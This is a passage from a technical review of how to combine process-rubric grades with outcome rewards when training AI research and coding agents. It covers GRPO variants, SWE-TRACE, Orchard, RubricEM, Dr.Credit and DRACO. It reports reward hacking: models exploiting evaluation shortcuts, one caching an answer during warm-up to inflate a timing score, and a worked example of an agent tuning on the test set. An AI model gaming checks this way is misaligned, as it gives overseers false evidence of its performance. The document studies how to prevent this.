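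- **Feedback control** asks whether the agent keeps its best result and recovers from setbacks. Suppose its versions score 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7. It finishes at its best score, which earns 1 for retention. It needs two more versions to recover fully from the drop to 0.4, which earns 0.5 for recovery if it made no extra attempts in between. The average is 0.75.

Two models with similar final scores had quite different profiles:

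| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Recovery from setbacks alone | 0.614 | 0.323 |
| Scored versions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Gemini was worse at recovering from setbacks, though it appears to handle feedback better. It saved few versions, so it had few chances to make things worse, and a run with no setbacks gets its feedback score from retention alone. Li and colleagues therefore advise reading the measures alongside the number of versions.

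These formulas give the same answer every time and cost almost nothing to compute, although the full evaluation used about $100,000 of model inference. But they don't show why an agent made a change, or whether an idea it never tried was a good one. They also rely on the checker, so cheating can look like good research. When Li and colleagues had a language model classify the best solutions, 16 of 252 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. In a separate experiment, Gemini was given a task to speed up a calculation. It raised its score by storing the answer during the warm-up and returning it during the timed test, and the framing formula would count that increase like any other.

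*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) measures whether an agent's confidence in its result is justified, which a check that the code works would miss. Agents measured a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator to the temperatures. They could design up to four further experiments. On some tasks, the simulator left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The agents reported each property with a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

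The "sample" was itself a more detailed simulation, so the exact answers were known and code could score the ranges:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Both terms use a logarithmic scale, and a lower score is better. In one example, the true conductivity was 0.70. GPT-6 Astra reported a range of 0.68 to 0.72 and scored 0.025. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 0.80 to 1.75 and scored 2.66, because its range was wide and excluded the true value.

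Weston and colleagues ran nine models on 93 tasks, three times each. When the simulator lacked real physics, the ranges from Claude Fable 5.2 contained the true value 99% of the time and those from GPT-6 Astra 94%. For the other seven models at their default settings, the figure was between 20% and 62%.

The action logs help explain the difference. On these tasks, Astra ran a gentle heating experiment, in which the flawed simulator was more accurate, in 70% of its runs, while Opus did so in 8%. Astra also usually based its answer on one set of data that the simulator fitted well. Correctly diagnosing the problem mattered less. Astra's ranges contained the truth 82% of the time even when it did not name the missing physics, compared with 77% for Opus when it named the physics correctly. A rubric that gave most of its credit for a correct diagnosis would therefore overrate Opus.

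A criterion for gentle heating instead could also mislead. When Weston and colleagues told three Claude models to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate, Opus and Sonnet ran gentle experiments in nearly every run. All three models' estimates improved, but their ranges also narrowed, and the share of ranges containing the truth rose by at most seven percentage points. Without that advice, Opus at its highest reasoning setting reached a share of 93%, although it ran gentle experiments in only 18% of runs. It chose more carefully which data to trust and reported ranges that better reflected its uncertainty. The criterion would have given Opus low marks for this approach, even though it worked, and high marks to the models that copied Astra's method.

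## Combining process grades with outcome metrics in one reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each run, so a team that wants to train on both an outcome metric and a process grade must combine them. The choice of rule matters most when the two disagree. Suppose four runs at the classifier task get these scores, where O is the outcome metric and P is the rubric score:

| Run | What happened | O | P |
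|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuned the classifier on the test set | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | Followed nearly all the house rules and found a good improvement | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | Followed most of the rules but found little | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | Matched B's result but kept poor records | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Here P is the rubric score without the gate on test-set use, which appears below as a separate rule. The next table shows each run's reward minus the group's average under seven rules. These differences are the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

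| Rule | Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | O | +0.225 | +0.025 | −0.275 | +0.025 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 × O + 0.5 × P | −0.075 | +0.175 | −0.025 | −0.075 |
| Product | O × P | −0.173 | +0.278 | −0.033 | −0.073 |
| Gate | O, or 0 after tuning on the test set | −0.450 | +0.250 | −0.050 | +0.250 |
| Tie-break | O + 0.1 × P | +0.188 | +0.058 | −0.253 | +0.008 |
| Process floor | O + 0.5 × (P − 0.7) | +0.038 | +0.188 | −0.163 | −0.063 |
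| Gate and tie-break | O + 0.1 × P, or 0 after tuning on the test set | −0.503 | +0.288 | −0.023 | +0.238 |

### What the agent learns under each rule

With the outcome alone, training reinforces A most strongly, so the agent learns to tune on the test set.

A **weighted sum** with equal weights puts B well ahead and A below average, but it gives A and D the same advantage, although A's accuracy is inflated and D only kept poor records. A high enough outcome score can offset any fault, and A leads again once the weight on O exceeds about 0.78. Good records can also offset poor results. An agent that achieved almost nothing (O = 0.1) but kept perfect records would get a reward of 0.55, the same as A or D.

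A **product** makes it harder to offset one score with the other. It also rewards good process more when the outcome is good. Raising P by 0.1 adds 0.09 to A's reward but only 0.04 to C's. A serious drawback on hard tasks, where most runs have an outcome score of zero, is that a careful failure gets the same reward as a careless one. Rubrics with negative criteria can also push P below zero, in which case a better outcome lowers the reward, so the team should raise any negative P to zero before multiplying.

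The **gate** discourages A far more than any other run. But it gives B and D the same advantage, so the agent learns nothing about keeping records. A's zero also raises the honest runs' advantages by lowering the group's average from 0.675 to 0.45. D's advantage rises from +0.025 to +0.25, even though D did nothing differently. If all four runs fail the gate, the agent learns nothing.

A **tie-break** uses the process grade only to separate runs with equal outcomes. Accuracy figures rarely tie exactly, so the team has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore. If P is between 0 and 1, giving it a weight of 0.1 lets it reverse only gaps in O smaller than 0.1. B now ranks above D, as it should, but A still ranks first, so this rule is safe only if the team trusts the outcome metric.

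A **process floor** requires the average process grade to be at least 0.7 while training maximizes the average outcome. One common way to train with such a constraint is to add λ × (P − 0.7) to the reward, where P is a run's process grade, then raise λ while the average grade is below the floor and lower it towards zero while the average is above. The four runs average 0.575, so λ would rise. B's reward overtakes A's once λ passes about 0.29, and the table uses λ = 0.5. At any one moment the reward is a weighted sum, but the team sets the minimum average grade and the weight is adjusted during training.

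The floor has weaknesses too. It applies to the average, so nine runs at 0.75 and one at 0.25 satisfy it, even though the run at 0.25 may have cheated. If the agent cannot reach the floor, λ keeps growing until the outcome hardly affects the reward. Applying the floor to each run separately would turn it into a gate and cancel the rewards of both A and D. C would then have a positive advantage, so training would reinforce the run with the weakest classifier of the four.

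For this task, combining the gate with the tie-break gives the most sensible order: B, D, C, A. The gate handles the one fault that makes the outcome false, and the tie-break rewards better records without letting them outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

### Why equal weights may not mean equal influence

In the example, the process grades vary more than the outcomes (standard deviation 0.29 versus 0.18), so differences in P affect an equally weighted sum more than differences in O. Real accuracies might differ by only two or three percentage points while rubric scores range from 0.2 to 0.9. Differences in the sum would then come mostly from the process grades.

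*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately. Within each group, it subtracts the average O from each O and divides by the standard deviation of O, then does the same for P. It adds the two results after multiplying each by its weight. A final normalisation across the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

| Method, equal weights | A | B | C | D |
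|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards, then normalise | −0.73 | +1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| Normalise each reward, then add | −0.05 | +1.28 | −0.75 | −0.47 |

Separate normalisation, shown here before the batch step, gives the outcome more influence. C drops to last place, and A rises almost to the average because its excellent outcome and terrible process nearly cancel out. This would be reasonable if A's accuracy were real, but it isn't, so the team still needs the gate.

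The method also keeps information that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two pass/fail rewards and two runs, and one run earns neither reward. GRPO gives the other run the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. With separate normalisation, the advantage is twice as large if the run earns both. Some differences still disappear. When two runs earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, Liu and colleagues expect non-zero advantages, but with equal weights each run's normalised rewards add up to zero.

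The tests of the method covered tool calls, mathematics and programming problems, not research. Over five training runs of a small model, the average accuracy of its tool calls was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with separate normalisation and 76.3% with GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the same algorithm to train an agent that answers questions by searching.

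A different experiment is more relevant to process grades. The team rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping each answer within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier, so one model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell. With another model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. What helped was to give credit for length only when the answer was correct. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the results for that model were:

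| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

A research agent may similarly find it easier to write log entries than to improve a classifier. The equivalent remedy would be to reward process only when the outcome passes a threshold. But with a threshold of 0.6, run C would get no credit for its careful work, and a team that wants honest reports of failed ideas may not accept that.

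Normalisation can also magnify noise from the judge. If four runs get process grades of 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81, separate normalisation turns those differences into −1 and +1. Ordinary GRPO does the same whenever the outcomes tie. The advantages then depend only on the process grades, and their weight cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.5. A team that gives an unreliable judge a tiny weight may still be training only on that judge's grades in every group where all the runs fail.

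### Why a process bonus can change the best strategy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when adding a reward leaves the best strategy unchanged. They wanted to give agents useful feedback before the end of a task, but a badly designed reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In an earlier experiment they discuss, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

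Their solution, potential-based shaping, assigns each state of the task a number called its potential, Φ, and pays the agent for changes in it:

bonus for a step = γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the bonuses for a whole run add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every final state also has a potential of zero, all runs from the same start receive the same total bonus, so the best strategy stays the best. An agent that rides in a circle gains no net bonus, because it loses on the way back what it earned on the way out. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus that depends only on the step taken and the states before and after it can guarantee to preserve the best strategy in every task.

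In the classifier task, the potential might be 0 at the start and 0.2 once the agent has run the baseline. The agent gains 0.2 when it runs the baseline and loses 0.2 when the run ends and the potential returns to zero. The bonus therefore totals zero whether or not the agent runs the baseline. It gives the agent earlier feedback without adding to the total reward for a run that includes the baseline.

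A process grade, by contrast, is usually meant to change the ranking, because the team wants B to beat A even though A has the higher outcome score. Adding P at the end of a run does this because the total bonus differs between runs, which is also why it lacks the guarantee. Losing the guarantee would be a mistake if O measured everything the team cared about, but accuracy on a misused test set does not.

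Potential-based shaping also has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in a run the same advantage. Each run in the group receives the same total bonus, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. The technique can help only algorithms that assign credit to individual steps or turns.

### SWE-TRACE: putting the tests first

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used a tie-break to train agents that fix software bugs. Their reward is:

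reward = w × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × P

The outcome's weight, w, must be between 0.5 and 1, but the paper does not report the value used. If w is 0.75, failing runs earn between 0 and 0.25 and passing runs earn between 0.75 and 1, so every passing run scores higher than every failing one. The formula is an ordinary weighted sum, but because the outcome has only two values, the process grade serves as a tie-break between runs with the same outcome.

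Even so, training can favour an agent that fixes fewer bugs, because training maximises the average reward. With w at 0.75, an agent that passes 65% of the time with an average process score of 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.61. One that passes 60% of the time with an average process score of 0.9 earns 0.68. A larger w would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

For each bug, a model writes a rubric that specifies which files and functions matter, what kind of edit to make, how a disciplined run should proceed and how many steps are reasonable. A process reward model then gives the finished trajectory a score, P. Han and colleagues trained this model on pairs of trajectories, some of which included one passing run and one failing run. P therefore partly reflects the outcome, so the reward partly counts the outcome twice.

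They tested two sizes of model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source projects:

| Model | Before RL | RL on tests only | RL on tests and rubric | Tokens per bug, tests only | Tokens per bug, tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 29,800 | 26,800 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 30,600 | 27,600 |

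Adding the rubric raised the scores by 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points, or about a dozen more bugs fixed by each model. The standard error of a single score on 500 bugs is about two points, so neither gain is convincing alone, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because both models improved. Training on tests alone lowered the smaller model's score, and training with the full reward raised it only 1.1 points above where it started. Token use fell by about 10%, which is consistent with a rubric that discourages unnecessary steps.

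### Orchard: grading process independently of the outcome

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, tried to separate the two grades more cleanly. Their team, led from Microsoft Research, observed that a reward based on hidden tests treats a lucky fix exactly like one that the agent has checked thoroughly. It also gives no signal when every run in a group fails. They therefore had a judge read the whole trajectory and score it from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

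| Dimension | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | A small fix to the root cause, in files the agent has read | 0.15 |
| Relevance of the agent's own tests | They show the bug before the fix and check the same behaviour afterwards | 0.18 |
| Coverage | They include edge cases as well as the main case | 0.12 |
| Rigour | They check exact results instead of just printing "works" | 0.15 |
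| Discriminativeness | A wrong or incomplete fix would fail them | 0.14 |
| Regression guard | The agent ran existing tests to see whether it had broken anything | 0.12 |
| Verification integrity | The tests really ran, and the agent acted on any failures | 0.14 |

Six of the seven dimensions, which carry 85% of the weight, concern how the agent checked its own work. The process grade is the weighted average of all seven, with no minimum score required on any of them, so an agent that sees a test fail and submits anyway loses at most 0.14 for integrity.

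The prompt leaves out the hidden test results and tells the judge to grade as independently of them as possible. Error messages alone do not lower the score, because agents produce many of them while exploring. The judge penalises an agent for responding badly to evidence, such as ignoring a failure or misreading a test's output. Grading the process separately from the outcome means P can add information to O instead of repeating it.

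When official tests and a human developer's fix are available, the judge gets them as a reference, but may use them only to assess the relevance and coverage of the agent's tests and how well those tests distinguish correct code from incorrect code. It must not require the agent to make the same edit as the developer or penalise it for failing to run tests it could not see. The reference should make the grading more accurate, but it also makes the process grade less independent of the outcome, since a judge given the correct fix can often predict whether the agent's patch works.

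Peng and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters and averaged each result on SWE-bench Verified over three runs:

| Training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 61.4% |
| RL on the outcome reward | 69.1% |
| RL with the process reward | 69.7% |

They describe the process reward as an addition to the outcome reward, but their account of the method gives no formula or weight for combining the two, so it is unclear which of the rules above they used, if any.

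The two runs may also differ in more than the reward. The 69.1% run generated 16 attempts at each bug and, where possible, kept a set of eight in which three to five succeeded. The team doesn't say whether the process-reward run used the same sampling method. This could matter because the method reduces the number of groups in which every attempt fails, and a process grade adds the most in those groups.

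The improvement of 0.6 percentage points equals three bugs out of 500, well below the standard error of about two points for a single run. Testing both agents on the same bugs and averaging over three runs reduce that uncertainty, but a difference of three bugs is still too small to show that the process reward helped. During training with the process reward, the share of bugs fixed peaked at 70.3%, which is 0.6 points above the final score, a gap as large as the improvement itself.

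The average process grade rose to 0.76 during training, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent became better at checking its work. This is plausible, but the grades came from the same judge that supplied the reward. Evidence from people or a different judge would be more convincing. Reranking six attempts per bug with a separate model raised the score to 73.0%, a much larger gain than the process reward produced.

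### SciLENS: rewarding answers, plans and evidence

Research agents that search and write can combine similar rewards. SciLENS answers scientific questions from a local database of about 12 million papers, follows citations between them, and can draw charts. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SciLENS*, trained it with this formula:

reward = λ × format score + (1 − λ) × rubric score

The reward is a weighted sum of a format score, which is 1 or 0, and a rubric score. A judge model writes a separate rubric for each question, with weights that add up to 100. The design rewards correct final answers, early planning and claims grounded in evidence. However, an answer in the right format earns λ, the weight on the format score, even if it meets none of the rubric's criteria. Making the right format a condition for earning the rubric score, instead of adding a format score to the sum, would avoid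 this.

Zheng and colleagues then removed one kind of reward at a time. The first four benchmarks below measure correct answers, and the last two are the team's own. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Full reward | No answer reward | No planning criteria | No evidence criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASA | 46.4 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| SciFact | 85.9 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
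| PubMedQA | 73.8 | 77.5 | 64.3 | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| ScholarQA | 66.5 | 74.0 | 62.1 | 70.4 | 72.4 |
| Scientific fact and reasoning | 66.1 | 75.9 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Structural synthesis | 72.9 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 70.2 |

Removing the answer reward hurt performance most on five of the six benchmarks. On the first four, the agent performed worse than it had before RL. Training on planning and evidence alone apparently taught it to prioritize meeting the criteria over getting answers right.

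The opposite was true of structural synthesis, which requires the agent to combine many papers and present trends in charts. The planning criteria mattered most here, and without them the agent also scored below its starting point. An outcome reward for correct answers seems to give little guidance on this kind of work.

The result for structural synthesis is less certain than those for the first four benchmarks. The full agent's score had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across five evaluation runs, so a fall of 7.5 points is not large compared with that variation. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was also the model the team used to build SciLENS. The fall of 16.5 points on SciFact, where the standard deviation was only 1.4, is much harder to attribute to chance.

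### Research plans with no measured outcome

Sometimes a team has no outcome metric to combine with the process grade. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans without running any of the proposed experiments. They chose this approach because experiments are slow and costly, and in fields such as medicine it would be unethical to let a model learn by trial and error. Their reward is:

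reward = criteria satisfied ÷ total criteria − format penalty

A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a rubric of ten criteria for each goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans using the rubric, which was hidden from the model writing them. The penalty applied to plans longer than 750 words or without the required markers, because early experiments had produced ever longer plans.

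To satisfy a criterion, the relevant part of a plan must also follow seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details, justifying choices and avoiding unnecessary cost. Goel and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by comparing it with grading that checked only whether the plan addressed each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's plans satisfied 29.7% of the criteria after training with the guidelines, 19.8% after training without them, and 20.9% after training with the guidelines but without the specific criteria.

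To test the main model, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing its plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

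| Question to the experts | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The figure for better results is a prediction, since nobody carried out the plans. The experts' doubts about feasibility suggest that some would have been hard to execute. Rubric rewards can improve plans in ways that experts value, but this study did not test whether the plans lead to better research.

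The low feasibility score probably reflects a blind spot in the grader. During training, the frozen model rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as decreasingly efficient. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps, and later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They had no measured outcome, so they relied on a stronger model to decide when to stop, and they point out that a team training the strongest model available would need human experts instead.

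## Assigning process grades to the steps that earned them

An agent might plan its classifier experiments carefully and then analyse the results carelessly. A judge may detect both, but ordinary GRPO gives every token in the run the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the plan and the analysis together. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the problem gets worse as runs get longer.

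If careful plans lead to better results on average, training with a single reward per run will still reinforce them more often than it discourages them. But learning this way takes many runs, and agent runs are expensive.

Three methods from 2026 aim to speed up training by using a judge's criteria to assign different advantages to different parts of a run. RubricEM and Dr.Credit train agents that search and write reports, and DRACO trains agents that operate apps. None trains an agent that runs experiments.

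### Scoring a run in stages

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into four stages. In the first, the agent works out what the question requires and writes a checklist. In the second, it searches, compares what it finds with the checklist, and changes the plan if necessary. In the third, it reviews the evidence and outlines the report, and in the fourth it writes the answer. The team first taught Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work this way by having it imitate about 10,700 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent marks where each stage begins and ends, so software can split the run.

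During RL, the agent makes eight attempts at each question. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares them and, for each stage, writes criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. For the research stage, a criterion might ask whether the agent changed its searches when the evidence contradicted its assumptions. The judge can draw on the agent's own checklist but never grades against it, because an agent could then earn full marks by writing an easy checklist. The judge then scores every attempt on its criteria, and a weighted average gives each stage a score from 0 to 1.

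A plan is useful mainly for the work it makes possible, so each stage also gets credit for the stages after it:

stage return = the stage's own score + sum of (weight × score) over all later stages

In a run with three stages that score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, suppose each stage's return is its own score plus 0.5 times the sum of the later stages' scores. The first stage's return is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.2. The second stage's is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, and the last stage's is its own score, 0.6.

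The first stage has the highest return despite the lowest score, because more stages follow it. Li and colleagues therefore compare each stage's return only with returns from the same stage in other attempts, comparing plans only with other plans, for example. They use GRPO's usual normalisation to turn each return into an advantage, which they assign to all the text the agent wrote in that stage.

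The next table applies this to two invented runs, again with a weight of 0.5. Run X has the careful plan and the careless analysis.

| Stage | Score, run X | Score, run Y | Return, run X | Return, run Y | Advantage of X, stage returns | Advantage of X, report score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.10 | +1 | −1 |
| Analysis | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.10 | −1 | −1 |
| Report | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1 | −1 |

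If only the report counted, training would discourage everything in run X, including the plan. With stage returns, it reinforces the plan and discourages the rest. If the weight is above about 0.83, however, the poor analysis lowers the plan's return below run Y's, and training discourages the good plan again. RubricEM weights the answer at 0.8 in every earlier stage's return and the stages in between at 0.4 or 0.6. A plan can therefore earn up to 1 for its own quality and up to 1.8 for the later stages.

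### What RubricEM gained

After 1,400 steps of RL, the agent averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks. The table includes DR Tulu, an earlier open research agent of the same size that trained for 1,900 steps.

| Benchmark | RubricEM before RL | RubricEM after RL | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 39.0 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | 71.8 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
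| DeepResearchBench (long reports) | 43.0 | 47.8 | 43.4 |
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues' benchmark) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| Average | 49.2 | 55.5 | 53.6 |

RubricEM's lead over DR Tulu can't be attributed to stage credit alone, because the two systems used different search tools and learned from different teacher models. RubricEM also trains the model to write down lessons from finished runs, and during training the model receives these lessons when it tries the same question again or a similar one.

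To separate the effects, Li and colleagues trained four versions of the same starting model for 600 steps each. One received rewards only for its answers, one also received stage credit, one also received the lessons, and one received all three. On 100 questions from each benchmark, stage credit and the lessons each beat answer-only rewards on average, and the combination did best. The answer-only version also used criteria that changed during training, so changing criteria don't explain the advantage of stage credit. But Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain small differences.

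All four benchmarks use a language model to grade reports against written criteria, so a higher score is not independent proof of better research. An agent that has learned to score well with its training judge may have picked up habits that other graders also score highly, even though the agent had no access to the benchmarks' criteria and some of the graders come from a different company than the training judge.

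Questions with known short answers are a better check. On four such benchmarks, the agent's average rose from 67.8 to 73.5 during RL, even though RL used only questions that call for long reports. Most of the gain came from DeepSearchQA, a set of questions that require a lot of searching, where the score rose from 37.0 to 53.0. The agent seems to have become better at finding facts, but these results are for the full method, so stage credit may not be the cause.

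### Paying only for new evidence

RubricEM's research stage contains up to ten tool calls, which all share one advantage. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each turn its own credit. Every training question comes with a rubric, and for each criterion the judge keeps a list of the supporting evidence the agent has already found. When the agent opens a web page, the judge compares the page with those lists. For each criterion, the page earns 0.5 for valuable new evidence, 0.2 for partial new support and nothing for repetition. The turn's credit is the sum across criteria, capped at 1.

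Suppose a question has three criteria. The first page contains valuable evidence for one criterion and partial support for another, so opening it earns 0.7. The second page repeats this evidence and adds valuable evidence for the third criterion, so opening it earns 0.5. A third page with nothing new earns zero. The search that found these pages earns their combined credit of 1.2, capped at 1. A search also earns 0.1 for each criterion supported by the preview text of a result the agent never opens.

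The judge assigns this credit as the evidence arrives. It does not start from the finished report and trace each satisfied criterion back to the turns behind it, so an agent can earn credit for evidence it never uses. The reward for the report is there to discourage that. Zhu and colleagues normalise the credits across all research turns in the group and add the two signals:

advantage of a research turn = advantage from the run's overall reward + normalised credit of the turn

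If a run's overall advantage is −0.5 and one search has a normalised credit of +1.2, that search gets a total of +0.7. Training therefore reinforces the useful search even though the run was below average. The turn where the agent writes the report gets only the overall advantage.

Dr.Credit averaged 61.7 across four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for ordinary GRPO trained from the same model on the same data. It scored higher on every benchmark, by 2.9 to 4.4 points. These benchmarks also rely on language-model graders, and one consists of held-out questions from the training dataset, so they have the same weakness as RubricEM's benchmarks.

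The team then removed parts of the method and measured the effect on three of the benchmarks. Without turn credit, the average score fell by 3.5 points. When the judge ignored the evidence lists and credited each page on its own, the average fell by 3.0 points. Nearly all of the benefit of turn credit therefore came from crediting only new evidence. Removing the overall reward from the research turns lowered the average by 2.3 points, which suggests that the agent needs both the turn credit and the overall reward.

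The researchers also tried passing each turn's credit back to earlier turns, reduced by 5% for every turn in between. This lowered the four-benchmark average from 61.7 to 59.9. RubricEM also passes credit back, but between stages that depend on each other. In this test, a turn could receive credit for a later discovery it did not contribute to, which may explain the lower score.

Dr.Credit also shortened the agent's runs, from 13.2 turns early in training to 7.8 at the end. Although the judge had about 29 extra grading tasks per run, 200 training steps took 64 hours, compared with 75 for ordinary GRPO. With a limit of eight research turns, the agent's reports scored 67.7 on the held-out questions. The GRPO agent's best score under any limit was 66.4, reached with twelve turns.

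### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the agent improves, because criteria that every attempt meets don't affect the advantages. RubricEM's judge proposes new criteria each time a question comes up, and the software keeps at most two or three per stage, dropping those on which the eight attempts scored most alike.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on changing criteria. Its training method is unrelated to the research-agent benchmark also called DRACO. The agents work in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, on tasks such as following all the artists behind the indie songs in the user's playlists. Automated tests can check whether the agent succeeded, but the training never uses them, so they measure the result independently.

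For each task, training works as follows:

1. The agent makes six attempts.
2. The judge, GPT-5.4, proposes criteria from the task description and then adds more after reading each attempt, including ways in which the agent failed. It merges the proposals into one list.
3. The judge marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion, or the criterion as not applicable, and cites the steps responsible.
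4. Software drops every criterion that no attempt failed. An attempt's reward is (passes − fails) ÷ (passes + fails).
5. GRPO turns the rewards into an advantage for each run, and a formula divides it among the steps.

One criterion for the playlist task was that the agent used only the user's own playlists. A rubric shared by all 90 training tasks could not be that specific.

The formula starts with the quality of each step, which is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. In an above-average run, a step's share of the reinforcement is its quality divided by the sum of all the steps' qualities. In a below-average run, the formula uses 1 − quality instead, so the worst steps receive the most discouragement. A step's share is spread over its tokens, and writing more does not increase it. The paper traces one real run of seven steps:

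| Step | Criteria passed | Criteria failed | Quality | Share of the run's reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 (average of the others) | 14% |

This run failed three of its five criteria but still beat its group's average, so its advantage was positive. Training therefore reinforces even steps 4 and 6, though only a third as much as steps 1 and 2. With RubricEM or Dr.Credit, a bad part of a good run can get a negative advantage. DRACO prevents this so that a mistaken citation can't make training discourage a step in a good run.

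The next table gives the share of test tasks that agents based on Qwen3.6-27B completed, according to the automated tests.

| Training | 168 standard tasks | 417 harder tasks, including unfamiliar apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Reward from the automated tests | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed rubric and step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Changing criteria | 82.1% | 59.3% |
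| Changing criteria and step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% |

On the standard tasks, combining changing criteria with step credit helped much more than using either alone. On the harder tasks, DRACO beat the plain fixed rubric by only one point, which is no more than the usual variation between checkpoints. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs. They found that training on random rewards reached 74.0% on the standard tasks, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may not come from the criteria.

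Surprisingly, DRACO beat training on the tests that define success. This is probably because a list of criteria can still distinguish between six attempts when they all pass the tests or all fail them.

The fixed rubric had 21 criteria, and within about 25 training steps the agent was passing around 95% of them. When an attempt passes every criterion, all its steps have the same quality, so step credit can't distinguish between them. By the last quarter of training, step credit had no effect on 92% of runs with the fixed rubric, compared with 57% with changing criteria.

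When the criteria change during training, progress is harder to follow, because a reward of 0.8 late in training may reflect a harder rubric than the same reward did earlier. A team can track progress by also scoring the runs on a fixed rubric that it doesn't use for training, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

A more serious risk is that important rules disappear. In the classifier task, the criterion on test-set use may drop out once every attempt obeys it. A later violation would then go unpenalized unless the judge wrote the criterion again. Gates should therefore stay in a permanent list. RubricEM has such a list for the final answer, but not for the earlier stages.

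### When judge error outweighs finer credit

Every additional score gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Li and colleagues worked out a condition under which stage returns are still worth using. They imagine a perfect judge that knows the true quality of every stage, and ask whether stage returns from a real judge or the final score alone would come closer to the perfect judge's training signal. For any given stage, stage returns are certain to come closer if:

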